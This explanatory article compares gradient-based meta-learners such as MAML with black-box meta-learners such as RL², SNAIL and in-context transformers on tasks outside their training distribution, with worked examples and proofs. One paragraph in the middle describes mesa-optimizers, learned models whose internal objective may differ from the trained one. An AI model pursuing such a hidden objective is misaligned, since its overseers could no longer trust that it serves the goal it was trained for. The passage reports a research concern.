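# Gradient-based and black-box meta-learners on tasks outside their training distribution

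## What are the two kinds of meta-learner, and what counts as an unfamiliar task?

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system on many tasks so that it learns a new task quickly, often from a handful of examples. Ordinary training covers one task at a time. A network that can tell cats from dogs generally cannot tell cats from horses, and retraining it takes another large set of labelled photographs. A meta-learner trained on many such pairs of animals can often learn a new pair from a few photographs.

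*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) follows two lines of work, each of which began with a landmark algorithm in 2016 or 2017. A gradient-based meta-learner adapts to a new task by gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. It calculates how the error changes with each weight (an adjustable number inside the network), then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A black-box meta-learner, which Hoppmann and Scholz call "memory-based", keeps its weights fixed on a new task. It takes the task's examples as input and adapts only through its activations, the temporary values it computes on the way to an answer. The two kinds can do about equally well on tasks like those in training. Researchers disagree over which does better on tasks unlike those in training, and the disagreement is hard to state without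 first defining "unlike".

### Fitting a sine curve from five points

The usual toy problem comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Each task is one sine curve,

$$y = A\sin(x+\gamma),$$

with its own amplitude $A$ (its height) and phase $\gamma$ (its sideways shift). The meta-learner receives a few points on the curve, with inputs $x$ between −5 and 5, and has to predict $y$ at other inputs in that interval. With five points the problem is 5-shot regression. To make a task, a computer picks $A$ at random between 0.1 and 5.0 and $\gamma$ at random between 0 and $\pi$, with every value in each range equally likely. That recipe is the task distribution: the probability distribution from which the training tasks come.

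Five points are too few to train a neural network from scratch, because infinitely many functions pass through them, but they are more than enough for a learner that already knows the curve is a sine wave of a given frequency, since only the amplitude and phase are unknown. Meta-training has to supply that knowledge. Finn and colleagues compared their method with a network trained on all the curves at once and then fine-tuned on the new points. That network overfitted badly, while the meta-learned one could predict the curve in one half of the interval when all its points lay in the other half.

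Meta-training runs one loop inside another. The inner loop adapts the learner to a single curve, using five points from it. The outer loop measures the adapted learner's error on fresh points from the same curve and uses that error to improve how the inner loop adapts. After tens of thousands of rounds, the outer loop stops, and only the inner loop runs on new curves.

### An inner loop made of gradient steps

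Finn and colleagues' own method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, and it learns nothing but the starting weights. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, write its objective in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}'_j,\ \theta-\alpha\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_j,\theta)\big)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $\theta$ is the set of starting weights, the same for every curve.
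- $\mathcal{D}_j$ holds the five points from curve $j$, and $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_j,\theta)$ is the squared error of the unadapted network on them.
- $\nabla_{\theta}$ turns that error into a gradient, one slope per weight.
- $\alpha$ is the step size. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the gradient from $\theta$ gives the adapted weights for curve $j$, and this subtraction is the entire inner loop.
- $\mathcal{D}'_j$ holds the fresh points, so the outer $\mathcal{L}$ is the error after adapting, on data that the inner loop did not use.
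- The sum runs over the training curves, and the outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that makes it small.

The starting network doesn't have to fit any curve well, because the objective measures only the error after the inner step. The outer loop has to differentiate through that step, which means taking a gradient of a gradient. This takes a lot of computation, but Finn and colleagues found on an image benchmark that dropping the second derivatives made it about a third faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

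A person chooses the step size and the number of steps. Finn and colleagues took one step of size 0.01 on the sine curves, and Finn and Levine took five of size 0.001. At test time the learner still updates by subtracting the gradient of the loss, so an engineer can run more steps than training used, or supply twenty data points where training used five. Finn and colleagues found that the error kept falling after the single step they had trained for. A learner is consistent if such steps reach the right answer on any task given enough data, which requires further assumptions.

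### An inner loop with no steps in it

Finn and Levine write the black-box kind much more briefly:

$$\hat{y}^{*} = g(\mathcal{D}, x^{*};\ \phi)$$

A network $g$ takes the task's data $\mathcal{D}$ and a test input $x^{*}$, and outputs the prediction $\hat{y}^{*}$. Its weights $\phi$ stay fixed after the outer loop. For a sine curve, the network takes five input-output pairs and a sixth input, and outputs one number. The formula has no loss, gradient or step size, so there is no extra gradient step to run. If $g$ does something like curve fitting, that is because curve fitting lowered the error during meta-training.

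*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network for $g$, which processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a system acts and collects rewards. At every step the network receives the current state of the environment, the last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets when a new environment begins, so information from a first attempt at a maze is available in a second attempt at the same maze. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole series of episodes.

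This produces something that can fairly be called learning. Duan and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, which are like a row of slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, their network collected an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical strategy with optimality guarantees. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The test problems came from the training distribution, so these scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

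Earlier recurrent meta-learners had to store everything they remembered in a hidden state of fixed size. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) blamed this bottleneck for their weak results and introduced SNAIL, which can access the whole sequence. SNAIL takes a list of labelled examples followed by one without a label, and outputs the missing label. Some of its layers are temporal convolutions, which combine each position with positions at set distances before it. Others use attention, which looks up any earlier item by its content. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, relies on attention for nearly all of the mixing between positions. When a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, the prompt serves as $\mathcal{D}$ and the formula is the same.

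### The ground between the two

MAML and SNAIL sit at opposite ends of a range, and several methods lie between them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, move one notch away from MAML. Their inner step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D},\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a list with one learned step size per weight and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The step still depends on the gradient but usually points in another direction. If every entry of $\alpha$ is positive, a small enough step of this kind lowers the loss on the task's own data. The formula does not keep the entries positive, however, so part of the guarantee that comes with plain gradient descent has already gone. On sine curves from the training distribution Meta-SGD beat MAML by a wide margin in the tests that Li and colleagues ran. MAML's hand-set step size mattered too: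 its error went up when they changed it from 0.01 to 0.1.

Ravi and Larochelle's Meta-LSTM goes further and learns the update rule itself, using a recurrent network that receives the gradients and outputs the weight changes.

| Method | Set by hand | Learned in the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Loss, gradient step, step size, number of steps | Starting weights |
| Meta-SGD | Loss, form of the step, number of steps | Starting weights, one step size per weight |
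| Meta-LSTM | Loss, use of its gradient as input | Starting weights, update rule |
| RL², SNAIL, transformers in context | Architecture and input format | The whole inner loop |

Mishra and colleagues argue for black-box meta-learners because some families of tasks have a better strategy than gradient descent, and a method that hard-codes gradient descent will never discover it. Sine curves are one such family. Any curve $A\sin(x+\gamma)$ equals $a\sin x + b\cos x$ for some $a$ and $b$, so simple algebra can recover the whole curve from almost any two points, without gradient descent. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off in which black-box methods can specialise better to the task distribution but generalise less well to novel tasks.

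Learned inner loops are also relevant to a concern in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define a mesa-optimizer as a learned model that itself runs an optimisation process, searching for whatever scores well on an internal objective. That objective may differ from the one the model was trained on. Much of their concern is with inner optimisers that nobody intended, whereas people build the inner learner in a meta-learner on purpose.

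### Three distances from home

Suppose a meta-learner trains on curves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5.0 and phases from 0 to $\pi$. A curve with amplitude 3.2 and phase 1.0 is a new task because training almost certainly never produced that exact pair, though it produced many similar pairs. Most published results on "new tasks" are of this sort, and Finn and colleagues state that their test tasks come from the training distribution. Mishra and colleagues' formal set-up allows the test distribution to differ from the training one, as long as the two are similar. Readers therefore have to check whether an "unseen task" comes from the training distribution or a different one.

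A curve of amplitude 8 is an out-of-distribution task because the training recipe gives it probability zero. Adapting to it is task extrapolation, since it differs from the training tasks only in having a parameter past the end of the range. The inputs are still between −5 and 5, but the curve spends about 57% of each cycle more than 5 away from zero, where no training curve went.

The deeper reason to call this extrapolation is that training error does not determine what a learner will do on such tasks. Consider two procedures a black-box learner might have learned. One solves for $a$ and $b$ as above. The other compares the five points with a fine-grained catalogue of training curves and returns the closest match. Both have practically no error on every training task, so minimizing that error in the outer loop does not favor the first. At amplitude 8, the first is still exact, but the second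 returns a curve no taller than 5. MAML has a similar problem. Its gradient steps are still computed to reduce the error on the five points, but the shape between the points depends on starting weights that the outer loop tuned for shorter curves.

Finn and Levine also tested phases from $\pi$ to $2\pi$, which change the task in a different way. Adding $\pi$ to the phase turns a sine curve upside down. Every training curve is at or above zero at $x=0$, and every curve in the new range is at or below it. The new curves have output values that are familiar from training, but in a new arrangement.

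A task can also differ in structure from the training tasks, as a square wave or a straight line does when the training tasks are sine curves that vary only in amplitude and phase. Whether a task counts as structurally different depends on the training distribution. A sine curve of frequency 1.1 is different from the curves of Finn and colleagues, which all share one frequency, but it is routine for a learner trained on the curves of Li and colleagues, whose frequencies range from 0.8 to 1.2. Hoppmann and Scholz reserve "out-of-domain" for tasks with a different loss, different transitions between observations or a different observation space, which can be a larger change than any of these.

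### Measuring graceful degradation

A learner can't be expected to do as well at amplitude 8 as at amplitude 3. The useful property is graceful degradation, which means that performance falls gradually as tasks move away from training and that more data or computation can recover it. Both parts can be measured using $E(d, K, n)$, the average error after $K$ examples and $n$ inner steps on tasks at distance $d$ from the training range, where amplitude 8 has $d = 3$. When $K$ and $n$ are fixed, error rises gradually with $d$ if the learner is graceful and sharply if it is brittle. Raising $K$ or $n$ at a fixed $d$ then shows how much of the lost accuracy returns.

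The catalogue procedure shows that a learner can pass one test and fail the other. When the procedure is given many evenly spread points from a curve whose amplitude $A$ is greater than 5, its best match is the curve of amplitude 5 with the same phase. Its mean squared error over full cycles is then $(A-5)^2/2$, which is 0.5 at amplitude 6 and 4.5 at amplitude 8. The error rises gradually, but a thousand more points would not reduce it at amplitude 8, because the catalogue has no curve of that amplitude.

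Taller curves produce larger errors for reasons unrelated to learning. A learner that always answers zero has a mean squared error of 12.5 at amplitude 5 and 32 at amplitude 8. Dividing the error at each amplitude by this baseline makes the two comparable. Phase is a poor measure of distance from the training range beyond $3\pi/2$, because a curve of phase $2\pi$ is the same as a curve of phase 0, which training covered.

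Recovery is also harder to test fairly for a black-box learner. Finn and Levine could raise the number of steps $n$ for MAML while reusing the same five points, but a black-box learner has no $n$ to raise. It can only take more examples, and a long list of examples may itself be unfamiliar. Mishra and colleagues trained SNAIL for image classification on one to five examples per class, so testing it on fifty per class would add a second departure from training. For a square wave, the difficulty is that there is no agreed distance $d$ from a family of sine curves, so the only test left is recovery, meaning whether more data or more steps reduce the error.

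## Does fixing the inner update to gradient descent limit what can be learned?

MAML learns only its starting weights, whereas a black-box meta-learner learns its entire inner loop, so MAML looks like the less capable of the two. With a shallow network it is. Take a network that computes a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ and has one adjustable layer $w$, so that its prediction is $w\cdot\phi(x)$. After one gradient step on a single labelled example $(x,y)$, using half the squared error as the loss, its prediction at a test input $x^{*}$ is

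$$w\cdot\phi(x^{*})+\alpha\,\big(y-w\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x^{*}).$$

This is a straight-line function of the label $y$, however good the features are. Suppose the tasks are exponential curves, $y=e^{cx}$. A point at $x=1$ with height $y$ determines the whole curve, and the height at $x=2$ is $y^2$. The shallow learner can't produce $y^2$ for every curve, but a black-box network could learn to square the label.

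Finn and Levine proved that with enough depth, fixing the inner update to gradient descent does not limit what can be learned. They studied universality, the ability to approximate any function from a training set and a test input to a prediction. For black-box meta-learners, universality follows almost directly from the standard theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, because the training set is one of those inputs. In MAML the training set affects the prediction only through a gradient, so that theorem is not enough to prove universality. Finn and Levine's result concerns deep networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They argue that for any continuous target function on a bounded range that ignores the order of the training examples, some deep enough network has starting weights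 from which a single gradient step approximates the function as closely as desired.

The definition compares predictions rather than weights because some learning methods never produce a set of weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function (Finn, 2018, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*).

### Writing the data into the weights

The proof constructs the starting weights by hand and is easiest to follow with one labelled example. The gradient for a single weight matrix is then the product of two vectors, the activations that entered the layer and the error signal that came back from the output, so it has rank 1. For any new input, a step along this gradient changes the layer's output only along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on how well the input lines up with the old activations. One gradient step on one matrix can therefore record very little.

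Finn and Levine get around this limit by stacking $N$ linear layers. Before the gradient step, the stack can represent only what a single linear layer can, since a product of matrices is itself a matrix. But the step changes each layer separately, and to first order the product changes by a sum of $N$ different rank-1 matrices, which can have rank $N$. ReLU layers work too, as long as every value passed to a ReLU is non-negative.

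The next trick is to split each layer into blocks that do not mix. One block carries features of the input forward. Another carries nothing forward before the step, but the label's error signal travels back through it. The gradient step multiplies the forward and backward signals together, and this creates new connections from the first block to the second. When a test input arrives, a signal leaks across these connections, and a final network reads it. The prediction after the step is

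$$\hat y^{*}=h\Big(-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\bar e(y)\,k_i(x,x^{*})\Big).$$

- $\bar e(y)$ is the error signal from the label, a vector that depends linearly on $y$.
- $k_i(x,x^{*})$ is a single number that compares the features of the training input with those of the test input at layer $i$.
- $A_i$ is a matrix set by the starting weights, and it can differ from layer to layer.
- $h$ is the final network, which is large enough to approximate any function of what it receives.

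With $K$ examples, the formula averages the sum over all of them.

Finn and Levine choose the starting weights so that the sum stores the label in a slot determined by $x$ and $x^{*}$. They divide the ranges of $x$ and $x^{*}$ into small cells and assign one layer to every pair of cells. The number $k_i$ is 1 if $x$ and $x^{*}$ fall in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $A_i$ puts the label into slot $i$ of a long vector. The sum is then a vector of zeros with the label in one slot. The slot's position gives $x$ and $x^{*}$ to within a cell, and its contents give $y$, so $h$ has enough information to compute any function of the three.

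For this to work, the network must also compute different features before and after the gradient step. Otherwise, each $k_i$ would be symmetric, and the learner could not distinguish a labelled point at 1 and a query at 2 from a labelled point at 2 and a query at 1. Finn and Levine therefore add a trainable number to the input. This number starts at zero and changes with the gradient step, so the network can treat test inputs differently from training inputs.

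In this construction, the gradient step copies the training set to where it is available to $h$, but does no learning in the usual sense. The network then relies on $h$ to do the same job as the black-box network $g$. By this proof, MAML is universal because a deep enough MAML network can contain a black-box learner.

### What the proof assumes

The label affects the weights only through the gradient of the loss, so it must be possible to work out the label from that gradient. Squared error meets this condition, since its gradient at a starting prediction of 0 is $-y$. So does cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because each class produces a different gradient. Absolute error does not, because its gradient has size 1 whatever the label, so labels of 2 and 4 produce identical updates. Finn and Levine also exclude hinge loss because its gradient is piecewise constant too. That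 looks too strict for two-class problems, where the hinge gradient at a prediction of 0 is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other. With absolute error, learned optimisers that receive only gradients can't distinguish such labels either, whereas a network that receives the labels directly can.

There are smaller conditions too:

- The derivation drops all terms of order $\alpha^2$ and above. Finn and Levine expect these terms to add expressive power, but do not prove it.
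- With numerical labels and squared error, no two training examples may have the same input. Labels in the same slot add up, so labels of 1 and 3 would look the same as 2 and 2.
- The step has to move the extra input away from zero. With squared error, a label of exactly 0 has no gradient, so nothing moves. Adding a constant that makes every label positive fixes this.

The construction is also enormous, and Finn and Levine call it "simple though inefficient". If it had to handle the sine curves, with inputs from −5 to 5 divided into cells of width 0.1, there would be 100 cells for the training input and 100 for the test input. That makes 10,000 pairs and about 10,000 linear layers. In each layer, the block that holds the labels would be a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, so these blocks would have about a trillion entries in total, almost all zero. The network that Finn and Levine trained on sine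 curves had two hidden layers of 100 units.

Finally, the theorem covers only supervised learning, as Finn states. This restriction matters because rewards carry much less information than labels. In reinforcement learning the inner loop is usually a policy gradient, an estimate of how the expected reward changes with each weight. In its simplest form, this estimate multiplies every term by a reward. If a robot searches half a maze and finds nothing, all the rewards are zero and so is the gradient, even though the search has ruled out half the maze. A recurrent network can keep that information in its hidden state. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (2024), methods with an explicit inner optimiser also usually do worse in practice than black-box methods on the training distribution, especially when the tasks vary widely and there is very little data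 to adapt to.

### Depth in practice

If gradient-based meta-learners need depth to express complicated learning procedures, a deeper network should help MAML even on tasks that a shallow network can solve. Finn and Levine tested this on cubic polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. The learner received 40 points from one polynomial and took one gradient step. They varied the network from one to five hidden layers, aiming for about 40,000 parameters each time. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks that received the polynomial's four coefficients as input, so these networks did not have to infer the polynomial from points.

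The comparison networks gained nothing from a second hidden layer, so one layer is enough to represent a cubic. MAML did clearly better with more depth, but its one-layer and two-layer networks also differed in size. A one-layer MAML network with the full 40,000 parameters did badly, so Finn and Levine reported a version with 250 hidden units and only a few thousand parameters. They also trained each model just three times. The result fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that the deeper networks used their depth in the way the proof does.

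A much simpler explanation comes from Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*. Their tasks are straight lines through the origin, with slopes $\theta$ drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. One model predicts $\hat y=cx$ and the other predicts $\hat y=abx$. Both can represent exactly the same lines. With plenty of data and a suitably scaled loss, one step changes the shallow model by

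$$c \leftarrow c-\alpha(c-\theta).$$

The best starting point is $c=0$, in the middle of the slopes, and one gradient step from there reaches only $\alpha\theta$. If the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the true slope $\theta$ is 3, the model ends up with a slope of 0.3.

In the deeper model, meta-training can settle on $a=1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $b=0$. The step then moves $b$ to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\theta$ and does not change $a$, so the new slope $ab$ is exactly $\theta$. With the same numbers, $a$ is about 3.16, $b$ moves to about 0.95, and their product is 3. The extra weight acts as a learned step size, since the step changes $ab$ by $\alpha a^2$ times the error, and $\alpha a^2=1$. It does not let the model represent any new functions. The shallow model would also adapt perfectly if someone set its step size to 1 by hand.

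Arnold and colleagues found the same effect on images. MAML with a linear classifier did barely better than chance on two standard five-way benchmarks, Omniglot (handwritten characters) and CIFAR-FS (small photographs). Adding more linear layers improved it considerably, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single one can. They also kept the classifier small and trained a separate network to transform its gradients. On Omniglot, this raised the accuracy of a network with two convolutional layers from 66.6% to 96.6%. The benefit shrank as the classifier got deeper, so they concluded that the upper layers of a deep network act as a built-in optimiser for the lower ones. In their view, Finn and Levine had assumed that a network could be meta-trained successfully.

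Depth can also provably reduce the number of examples a new task needs. *A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning* (2020) considers linear tasks with $d$ inputs, where all the tasks share one hidden direction. With a single linear layer, any method that learns only a starting point needs at least on the order of $d$ examples on a new task. A two-layer linear network can learn the shared direction during meta-training, after which a new task needs a fixed number of examples, however large $d$ is. Both networks represent the same set of functions, so the difference comes entirely from how their starting weights can affect the update.

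### Universality without the enormous network

Finn and Levine's proof leaves open whether a network of reasonable size could do the same thing. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) studied a related question about ordinary training over many steps. They showed that if an algorithm can learn a family of functions in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, then a network whose size is bounded in the same way can learn the family equally well, up to a vanishing loss of accuracy, by gradient descent on one example at a time. The starting weights are specially built but don't depend on which function in the family is the target.

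*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes a network in which some weights store the algorithm's memory, one bit each, and the rest compute how that memory should change. To make gradient descent carry out the change, the network picks a label at random and outputs the opposite. If the picked label was correct, the output is wrong, and the resulting error produces a gradient that flips the required bits. As in Finn and Levine's proof, gradient descent serves only to write to memory.

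The result fails if each step averages over the full distribution or a large enough batch and the gradients contain some noise. Abbe and Sandon's main example is the parity problem. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in some hidden subset. Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so all wrong guesses are equally far from the truth. The gradient averaged over many examples is too small to distinguish from the noise. An algorithm that stores individual examples can find the subset with simple algebra. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that gradient descent on batches can still learn a good deal, by building a network whose gradient steps imitate algorithms that learn only from batch averages.

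None of this seriously limits MAML in its usual setting. MAML averages its gradient over the training examples, but Abbe and Sandon's lower bound on the error weakens as the batch shrinks, and with five examples it rules out very little. Their positive result doesn't transfer directly either, because it relies on many steps and MAML normally takes a few. It also shows only that suitable starting weights exist. Finn similarly calls expressive power in general a prerequisite for finding a learning procedure and "not a guarantee".

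### The same freedom allows bad learners

Expressive power is useful when ordinary gradient descent would go wrong. Finn gives the example of a learner that must learn a concept from positive examples alone. A standard classifier trained on such data can reduce its error by labeling every input positive. With the right starting weights, the same gradient steps could produce a sensible decision boundary.

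Universality also covers senseless learning procedures. Finn and Levine note that their construction can make the update produce any result, even when the gradient points in the wrong direction. For some starting weights, MAML computes the correct gradient for a label of 3, takes the step and then predicts −3. This is consistent with gradient descent's guarantee that a small enough step lowers the loss, because the final network in the construction switches behaviour abruptly as soon as the weights move. A small enough step would have to be far smaller than $\alpha$.

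MAML can also use the catalogue procedure for sine curves. One gradient step could write the five points into their slots, and the final network could do the matching. MAML would then fail at amplitude 8 exactly as a black-box learner using the same procedure would. The theorem therefore answers the objection that MAML is less expressive in supervised learning, but it gives no reason to expect better extrapolation. If MAML extrapolates better, the cause must be the procedures its outer loop tends to find, or the option of taking more steps at test time.

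Finn and Levine think that the outer loop will tend to find reasonable procedures. They argue that when the gradient points towards improvement, a much simpler network should be enough, without separate channels. This is a conjecture, although MAML did better on unfamiliar tasks in their experiments. The size of practical networks also offers some support. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units is too small to contain the construction's 10,000 layers of pigeonholes, so some of MAML's good behaviour may come from using networks that are too small to be universal. A smaller construction could weaken that argument, and Finn and Levine expect that one exists.

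## Why might a gradient inner loop keep working on unfamiliar tasks?

The usual answer is that gradient descent works to lower the error on the new task's own data, whatever the task is, whereas a fixed network applies a procedure that training shaped for other tasks. Finn turned the first half of this into a definition. A learning algorithm $f$ takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and a test input $x^{*}$ and outputs a prediction. It is consistent if

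$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty} f(\mathcal{D},x^{*})=y^{*}$$

for every test input $x^{*}$ with correct output $y^{*}$, where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of examples. The task distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so a consistent learner must eventually solve even tasks that have nothing in common with its training tasks. "Eventually" may be a long time, because the definition puts no limit on the number of examples. Finn was really interested in tasks slightly outside the training distribution, but thought performance on those too hard to measure when data are limited, and chose consistency as a simpler property related to it.

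Gradient descent is consistent, numerical problems aside, when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no dips except the lowest point) and some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly. There is no proof for deep networks in general. Finn relies on experiments in which large networks reached low training error, and claims only that MAML is as consistent as gradient descent. This leaves gaps. A dataset that grows without limit will outgrow any fixed network. MAML also starts from weights that the outer loop tuned to work well after a few steps on the training tasks, and good results from ordinary starting weights may not carry over. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that the theory assumes success from any starting weights. They follow convention in calling MAML consistent but note that deep reinforcement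 learning algorithms typically aren't, and they devised scores to measure consistency in practice.

A recurrent learner such as RL² has no such guarantee of consistency. Its hidden state may not be able to represent an unfamiliar task, and even if it can, the fixed weights may not produce the right output from that state. Unlimited data might not fix either problem. Finn writes that with black-box learners, "one can only hope for good extrapolation performance".

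### The Bayesian argument against black-box learners

The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection, since many methods work without one. A stronger objection is that we can predict the specific wrong answer a well-trained black-box learner will give outside its training distribution.

Suppose many training tasks begin with the same five examples. The network receives the same input for all of them, so it must make the same prediction, and under squared error the best prediction is the average of their correct answers. A task has more weight in this average if the training recipe produces it often or if it makes those five examples likely. Its weight is its posterior probability under Bayes' rule, which is proportional to its prior probability (how often the recipe produces it) times the probability of the examples under that task. The best prediction is therefore the posterior mean, and a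 network that fully minimises the outer loss will compute it, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made this argument for networks with memory that predict probabilities. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) applies it to transformers that learn in context, with squared error. In one example from the 2019 paper, the tasks are coins, and every bias is equally likely. After $t$ tosses with $h$ heads, the optimal probability for another head is $(h+1)/(t+2)$, so a learner needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its hidden states formed a grid much like one of those two counts plotted against each other.

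In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal learners. The researchers could also translate a network's hidden state into the optimal learner's summary of the data and get nearly the same outputs from it. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks retained details that an optimal learner discards, such as the order of the tosses.

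This optimality becomes a handicap on a task that the training distribution never produces. The task has zero prior probability, so its posterior probability stays zero whatever data the learner sees.

Rare tasks are much less of a problem. Ortega and colleagues give a standard bound for the case where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. Compared with a predictor that knew the task $\theta$ from the start, a Bayesian learner's total excess loss is at most

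$$\log\frac{1}{P(\theta)},$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the task's prior probability. A task with a prior probability of one in a million therefore costs at most about 20 bits in total, however long the sequence. When the prior probability is zero, the bound is infinite.

Kleijn and van der Vaart studied this case in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. The posterior concentrates near the closest possibility that the prior allows, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-probability per observation that a wrong model loses to the true one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that the usual conditions for Bayesian convergence don't guarantee this. Even when the posterior does concentrate there, the closest allowed possibility may be far from the truth. Gelman and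 Shalizi add in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that it may not give the best predictions either.

### Learning a slope of 3

A very small example shows both learners at work. Every task is a line through the origin,

$$y=wx+\text{noise},$$

and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. In training, the slope $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The new task has a slope of 3, and every input is $x=1$, so the learner receives a list of labels scattered around 3.

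For the Bayesian learner, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between slope $w$ and slope 3 is proportional to $(3-w)^2$, which is smallest within the allowed range at $w=1$. After five labels that average 3, the posterior mean is about 0.999, and further data only bring it closer to 1. The error settles at 2. The learner also becomes very confident, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.001 after those five labels. Nothing in the posterior indicates a problem, but comparing the labels with the predictions would show that they lie 20 standard deviations away. Gelman and Shalizi recommend making such checks outside the Bayesian calculation. The catalogue procedure for sine curves fails in the same way.

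Gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.1, has no range to respect. Given so much data that the noise averages out, each step changes the slope by

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,x^2\,(3-w).$$

With $x=1$, every step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so starting from $w=0$, the slope after $n$ steps is $3(1-0.9^n)$. If every input is 5 instead, each step multiplies the error by $1-0.1\times 25=-1.5$, so the slope overshoots further with each step.

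| Gradient steps | Error in the slope, inputs at 1 | Error in the slope, inputs at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 173 |
| 20 | 0.36 | about 10,000 |

The Bayesian learner, whose error is 2, has the lower error for the first three steps when the inputs are at 1, and at every step when they are at 5.

### What gradient descent needs

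The first requirement is that the inner loop takes enough steps. Here, it needs at least four to beat the Bayesian learner and about fifty to get within 0.02 of the right slope.

The step size must also suit the task. Here it must be below $2/x^2$, so at $x=5$ any positive value under 0.08 works, and 0.04 reaches the right slope in a single step. This limit depends on the inputs, and an unfamiliar task may well have unfamiliar inputs. A step size hand-tuned on the training tasks can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the slope. This failure is easy to notice because the loss on the task's own data goes up.

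More steps can't make up for too little data. Gradient descent converges to the slope that best fits the labels it has, so with a single label of 3.2 it converges to 3.2. The inputs also have to vary for the learner to be right everywhere. Suppose the model also has an adjustable intercept, $\hat y=wx+b$, with $w$ and $b$ both starting at 0. If every input is 1, they receive the same gradient and both end at 1.5. The prediction at $x=1$ is then correct, but at $x=2$ it is 4.5 instead of 6, and more examples at $x=1$ would not help. Different starting values would give a different answer at $x=2$, so where the data don't determine the answer, even a fully converged MAML learner relies on what it learned from the training tasks.

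The loss has to be informative, but in a weaker sense than the universality proof requires. For consistency, it is enough that the loss is lowest at the right answer and decreases towards it from elsewhere. Absolute error meets this condition, although the proof excludes it. With step size 0.1, the slope in the example moves up by 0.1 per step and reaches 3 after thirty steps. Rewards may not meet even this condition. In one of Xiong and colleagues' navigation problems, the reward is zero unless the agent is close to a hidden goal. Their MAML agent explored only in the direction where its training goals had been and found no reward there, so even unlimited data collected this way would contain no information about where the goal is.

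Finally, gradient descent must not get stuck. Suppose the model is a single ReLU unit, $\hat y=\max(0,wx)$, with a starting weight of −0.5. At $x=1$ it outputs 0, and a small change in $w$ doesn't change that, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves, even if $w=3$ would fit perfectly. Larger networks have many ways to reach a good fit, so they are less likely to get completely stuck, but nobody has proved that MAML's learned starting weights prevent it.

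### A fixed number of steps gives no guarantee

In its standard form, MAML takes the same number of steps at test time as it took in training. If it stops after five steps in the example, its slope is

$$(1-0.9^5)\,\bar y\approx 0.41\,\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. This is a fixed function of the data, just as a black-box learner's output is. With unlimited data from the task of slope 3, it gives a slope of 1.23, and the remaining error of 1.77 never shrinks. By Finn's definition this learner is inconsistent. Consistency belongs to gradient descent that runs until it converges, so MAML has it only if someone lets the number of steps grow.

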